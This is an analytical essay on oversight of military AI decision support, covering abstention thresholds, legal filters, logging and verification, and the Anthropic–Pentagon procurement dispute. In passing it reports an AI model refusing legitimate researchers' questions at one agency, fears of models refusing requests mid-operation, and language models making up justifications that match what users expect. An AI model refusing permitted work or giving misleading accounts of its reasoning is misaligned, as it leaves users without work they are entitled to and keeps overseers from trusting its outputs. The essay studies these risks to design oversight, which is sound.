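The case for a few specific duties is stronger than the case for a sweeping new law. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress calls on Congress to write safeguards into the defence bill. The ICRC recommends designs that let users challenge an output and check it against another source, with enough time to do so. A rule that the approving officer must see the date and origin of the evidence would have changed the eight-second case, and certification and logging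 could help enforce it. A ban on AI in targeting, by contrast, would also prohibit software that could find outdated records. A state could put the evidence rule in its own manual without waiting for a treaty, but outsiders can't rely on a manual that officials can rewrite in private.

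## Oversight designed around uncertainty

Showing officers the date and origin of the evidence helps them judge whether a record is still true, but other kinds of doubt need other measures, each of which takes time or money or reduces flexibility. Probasco and colleagues recommend several to commanders, from setting conditions for a system's use to reporting its failures. They argue mainly by analogy with how armed forces already handle guns, training and accidents, and give no data showing that headquarters that follow this advice make fewer mistakes.

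### Before a headquarters uses the system

Testing under changed conditions addresses distribution shift. An army could run its planning software with the radios jammed, decoys in the imagery, or a few outdated records planted in the database. Probasco and colleagues want users to know when a system performs well and when it performs poorly, so each condition needs its own score, which takes many test cases. If a system is right 90% of the time, testing it on 1,000 cases measures its overall accuracy to within about two percentage points. Splitting those cases equally among ten conditions leaves 100 for each, and the margin grows to about six points.

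Assaad and Williams point out that realistic tests of a military system may not be possible until people have made real decisions and seen the consequences. A test before use can therefore expose a bad system, but it can't show that a system that passes will work in the next war.

A stated scope lists the tasks, users and settings for which someone has tested the system. It helps show whether a good test record applies to the job at hand. Writing one is easy for a tool that only finds a sniper's blind spots in a picture, but much harder for a chatbot that vendors present as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because an officer can ask it anything. The user matters as well as the task. Probasco and colleagues say that a language model that summarizes reports for a trained intelligence officer could not responsibly be given to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its errors. With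 a narrow scope, the software will sometimes refuse a question it could have answered well.

Context-based authorization also specifies when and where a unit may use the system. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to authorize decision support much as the US Navy controls its Close-In Weapon System, a gun that shoots down missiles just before they reach a ship. The gun can fire without a human decision, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. Commanders would also change or end the authorization for decision support when conditions on the ground change.

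The comparison supports the general idea better than the details, because a crew can usually tell whether missiles are a threat, but a staff may not notice that the enemy has changed tactics in a way that makes the staff's software unreliable. The authorization therefore needs triggers that somebody can observe, such as a move to a new theatre, a new version of the model, or three wrong predictions in a week.

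A commander can withdraw a system only if the staff can work without it. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how hard withdrawal can be. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department barred its contractors from using the company while requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Regular exercises without the software would make withdrawal more realistic, though some days would be slow and frustrating.

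Operators also need training. Probasco and colleagues recommend classroom instruction followed by practice, with formal examinations for people whose systems support lethal decisions. These measures address doubt about whether users understand the software's limits. In the West Point experiment, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the comparison group, which is encouraging, but the experiment did not test a training course.

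### Dates and confidence on the screen

Once a system is in use, a date beside each source helps the officer judge whether the source is out of date. Records without a date should count as old. Minab shows why dates matter, but it is only one case. A staff can also calculate how often to recheck its records. If one site in 50 changes its use each year, a record has about a 1% chance of being wrong after six months. A staff that accepts no more than a 1% chance would check each record twice a year. For 1,000 records at five minutes each, this takes about 167 hours a year. A national database is much larger, so the staff would have to start with the sites in its current plans.

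A displayed confidence figure helps an officer judge a particular output only if the system is well calibrated. The screen should also show the evidence behind the figure. An officer learns much more from "97%, from 30 cases, none in this theatre" than from "97%". The extra detail takes up space and attention, so it is most worthwhile for the few outputs that lead to large decisions.

Language models need particular care. Probasco and colleagues warn that these models can make up justifications, which tend to reflect what the user expects instead of how the model produced its answer. An officer should therefore give little weight to a model's explanation of why it is confident.

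### When the system should abstain

An abstention rule sets out when software must stop recommending an action and pass the case to the staff. It is meant to keep the software from giving advice when its evidence is too weak to act on.

Suppose software advises a commander on whether to send his only reserve to the bridge. Sending it gains 1 point if the enemy's main attack comes there and loses 19 if the attack comes elsewhere. Holding it scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the main attack will come at the bridge, the average score for sending the reserve is *p* − 19 × (1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 19. This is positive only if *p* is above 95%, so the software should abstain at or below that level.

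| How often the system is right | Average result of committing |
|---|---|
| 97% | Gain of 0.4 |
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | Loss of 1.0 |

If the system reports 97%, the report passes the rule and the expected gain is 0.4 per decision. But if such reports are right only 90% of the time in this theatre, the commander loses 1.0 per decision on average. An error of seven percentage points turns the expected gain into a loss because a wrong commitment does so much harm.

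The rule should therefore use the accuracy measured in this theatre. A headquarters commits its reserve too seldom to measure that directly, but it can ask the software every day where the enemy will attack and record the answer, even when it doesn't commit the reserve. A month of daily predictions helps only a little, because a system with 90% accuracy has about an 18% chance of getting at least 29 of 30 right, which would make it look 97% accurate or better. Until there are more cases, the staff should treat the 97% as unproven.

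The threshold also depends on what happens if the reserve stays put. If the attack comes at the bridge and holding the reserve loses 3 points, committing it would have been 4 points better, so the threshold falls to 19 in 23, or about 83%. CSET recommends preparing forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change, and this threshold is one such setting. The commander should set it himself, because the scores used to calculate it are judgments about what outcomes are worth.

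An abstention rule based only on the system's confidence will fail when that confidence is wrong. The system should also abstain for reasons that don't depend on its confidence, such as contradictory sources or an outdated report. It should show that it is abstaining, because an officer who sees an empty screen may conclude that there is no threat.

The main drawback is that the software may give no advice in the confusing situations where a commander most wants it. If it abstains on half of all cases, the staff still needs enough people to handle that half.

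### Why legal prohibitions are not prices

A large enough gain can outweigh the 19-point loss in the reserve example. If a right commitment gained 100 points instead of 1, the rule would be to commit whenever the probability of being right was above 16%.

The software should remove legally forbidden plans before it scores the others, because military gain can't outweigh a legal prohibition. Suppose the reserve could reach the bridge unharmed by travelling in ambulances marked with the red cross, which the law of war forbids. If a programmer enters this as a penalty of 50 points, the software will recommend the plan whenever the military gain is greater than 50. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only raises the gain needed.

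Doubt about the facts can still affect whether a prohibition applies. For example, the staff may not know whether a building is a hospital. The law requires them to verify what it is and, while in doubt, to presume that it is protected. Multiplying a penalty by a 5% chance that the building is a hospital meets neither requirement. Proportionality does involve weighing, but it is a separate legal assessment that a good overall score for the plan can't replace.

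Software that automatically removes plans may wrongly exclude a lawful one, so a military lawyer should be able to see which plans it removed and why.

### Checking before an irreversible step

Independent verification can catch errors that the software and its database share only if the reviewer has information from outside both. It can also take as much time as the software saves. In a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, Summers acknowledges this problem and proposes using AI for some of the checking. A second system would act as a "red team", continually challenging targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It could also point out precedents or warn that a strike would upset an ally.

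Using a second system to check the first could catch mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss, but Summers does not test this. Like a human reviewer, the second system would need its own sources, and it should preferably use a different model from the first. The headquarters should test it by planting known mistakes in the material it checks.

Summers also describes a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander sees. Checking the recommendations can't reveal a good option that the software discarded. A staff could review a random sample of the discarded options each week. If 1,000 discarded options include 50 good ones, a sample of 60 will contain at least one good one about 95% of the time.

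No check can remove all uncertainty, and one way to deal with what remains is to review irreversible decisions more closely. If a commander can undo a mistake, he can act on weaker evidence and correct it later. Suppose reviewers have ten hours for 100 decisions, five of them irreversible. An equal split gives each decision six minutes. Spending an hour on each irreversible decision still leaves about three minutes for each of the others. However, reviewers become more likely to miss errors in those 95.

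Commanders can sometimes make a large decision more reversible by splitting it into steps. The reserve could first move to a road junction from which it can still turn back. But a series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result, as when the enemy sees the reserve moving and attacks early, so somebody has to judge the steps together.

### Logs, incident reports and recertification

After a decision, a log lets investigators find out what went wrong. Summers gives the example of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021. The review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, so the military could learn from the mistake. The military can't learn this way if nobody can follow how an AI system arrived at a target.

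A useful log records the recommendation, the version of the model, the sources and their dates, what the officer saw, how long he looked and what he decided. It should also include cases where the software abstained and recommendations that officers rejected, so that analysts can check whether officers are rejecting the right ones. Probasco and colleagues note that decision-support systems already store data, so keeping such records should be routine. The main drawbacks are the storage required and the risk that an enemy could steal the log and study how the headquarters decides.

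Incident reports help address faults that a single unit would rarely see. Suppose a fault appears once in 5,000 uses and each headquarters uses the system 500 times a year. One headquarters would see the fault about once a decade, but ten that share their reports would together see it about once a year. Probasco and colleagues recommend collecting reports centrally and having a "responsible AI officer" in each unit to file them, much as safety officers report accidents.

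They also want the military to publish some of the reports. Other armed forces could then avoid the same mistakes, and a government might more easily explain that an apparently aggressive act was a malfunction. The Pentagon was still developing its reporting process when they wrote in April 2025. The people who know most about an incident may fear punishment for reporting it, and secrecy could keep a warning from the units that need it.

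Recertification checks whether a unit and its software are still fit for use together. Probasco and colleagues want frequent or even continuous assessment, with performance data going to test experts and data scientists. This addresses slow changes in the model, the staff and the enemy. If certification takes two weeks and the supplier releases an update every four, a unit that waits for certification will install each update at least two weeks after its release. That delay is usually acceptable, but an urgent security fix may need a shorter check.

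A log makes the other two measures much more useful because it records how often officers used the system. Ten reported incidents in 100 uses is a far higher rate than ten in 100,000.

### Dividing responsibility

When several people and organizations contribute to a decision, each can assume another has done the checking. Amoroso and colleagues therefore recommend dividing responsibility clearly within the command structure and training people to resist both institutional and personal causes of automation bias.

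The reserve example suggests how to divide responsibility. The supplier should answer for the 97% figure, including how and where it was measured. The staff should answer for finding out that the system is right only 90% of the time in this theatre. The commander should answer for the figure of 19, which reflects his judgment of how bad a wrong commitment would be, and for the decision to use the system. If the supplier reported its tests honestly and the staff never checked the results locally, most of the fault lies with the headquarters. If the supplier knew of a weakness and hid it, much of the fault is the supplier's.

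This division works only if officers learn from both the contract and their training what the supplier is not responsible for, such as the underlying data in Palantir's case.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also want to limit what its customer does with the software. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2026, after the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

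Part of Anthropic's case, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that its models could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

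The Pentagon argues that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that suppliers who refuse work the department needs are a risk to its supply chain. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions in the court's account.

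The department also fears that a model might refuse requests in the middle of an operation and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court in Washington found this fear reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. According to the California order, the refusals were a problem with the ordinary commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and the company worked promptly to fix it. Amodei has said that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations, so the two sides seem to disagree about both what happened and what it means.

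The courts have split on the two designations. On 27 August the California court ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the law behind it did not require malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether, on this reasoning, a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

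On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that the ruling could discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products.

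Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare resembles a stated scope, since the company is saying what its product can't yet do reliably. Tests could show that the limit is too strict, or that a newer model no longer needs it. The limit on surveillance rests more on a view about citizens' rights, which accuracy tests can't settle. The Pentagon's argument about democratic authority is stronger there, because elected governments usually decide such questions, but Anthropic can reply that a company may refuse to sell something it considers wrong.

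The Pentagon's worry that a model might refuse requests applies whether or not a contract limits its use. Testing can measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests, and a contract can bar the supplier from changing the terms during an operation. Neither step would satisfy an official who objects to any private limit. A supplier's agreement to "all lawful uses" also doesn't make its model reliable for every such use.

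Limits set by suppliers are also weak protection for the public. Anthropic's were only contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon can also turn to other suppliers. By 1 May it had agreements with eight technology companies to use AI in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Limits meant to last therefore have to be in law or in the military's own rules.

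### Speed, oversight and the value of waiting

All these measures take time, and in Boyd's decision cycle the faster side has the advantage. On this view, a headquarters that stops to check the details may lose the battle to an adversary that skips the checks.

Summers argues that good oversight is itself an advantage. In British targeting, a legal adviser asks whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser asks whether they should. Summers imagines an enemy commander whom coalition forces could lawfully kill in a compound. The commander is in secret ceasefire talks, the compound is near an important cultural site, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Striking now might remove a dangerous enemy but end the talks and embarrass allies. A faster targeting system would not help anyone decide whether the strike is worthwhile.

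More generally, Summers believes restraint holds alliances together and keeps the public's support. This is plausible but hard to measure, and an ally's support may arrive too late to help a unit under attack. Summers doesn't defend existing reviews either, and thinks redesigned ones will probably require more trust in AI than governments are now comfortable with.

The essay illustrates the pressure with 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, or about 86 seconds per decision. But that would be the review time per target only if one person reviewed them all, one at a time, and nobody had checked any of them before the war.

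How much speed matters depends on what the staff would lose by waiting and what they could learn in that time. In the reserve example, the software is right 90% of the time, so committing at once loses 1.0 on average, while holding scores 0. Suppose a patrol could check the enemy's position, but by the time it reports, a right commitment will gain 0.6 instead of 1. If the patrol is always right, waiting for it gains 0.54 on average (0.9 × 0.6), so the delay is worthwhile.

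Suppose the patrol always recognizes a real attack but mistakes one feint in five for a real one. Waiting for its report then gains only 0.16 on average, because the commander will send the reserve to the wrong place 2% of the time and lose 19 each time. If the patrol is fooled by two feints in five, acting on its report loses 0.22 on average, so the commander would do better to hold the reserve and ignore the patrol.

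So waiting for more information is worthwhile only if a report can arrive in time, could change the decision, and is reliable enough to make up for the lost time. Waiting helps little if bad weather has grounded the drones, or if the enemy commander won't choose where to attack until after the reserve has to move.

A commander can sometimes reduce what he loses by waiting. If he moves the reserve to the road junction while the patrol is out, a correct commitment made when the report arrives might still gain 0.9. With the patrol that is fooled by one feint in five, the average gain then rises from 0.16 to 0.43, minus whatever he loses by moving the reserve.
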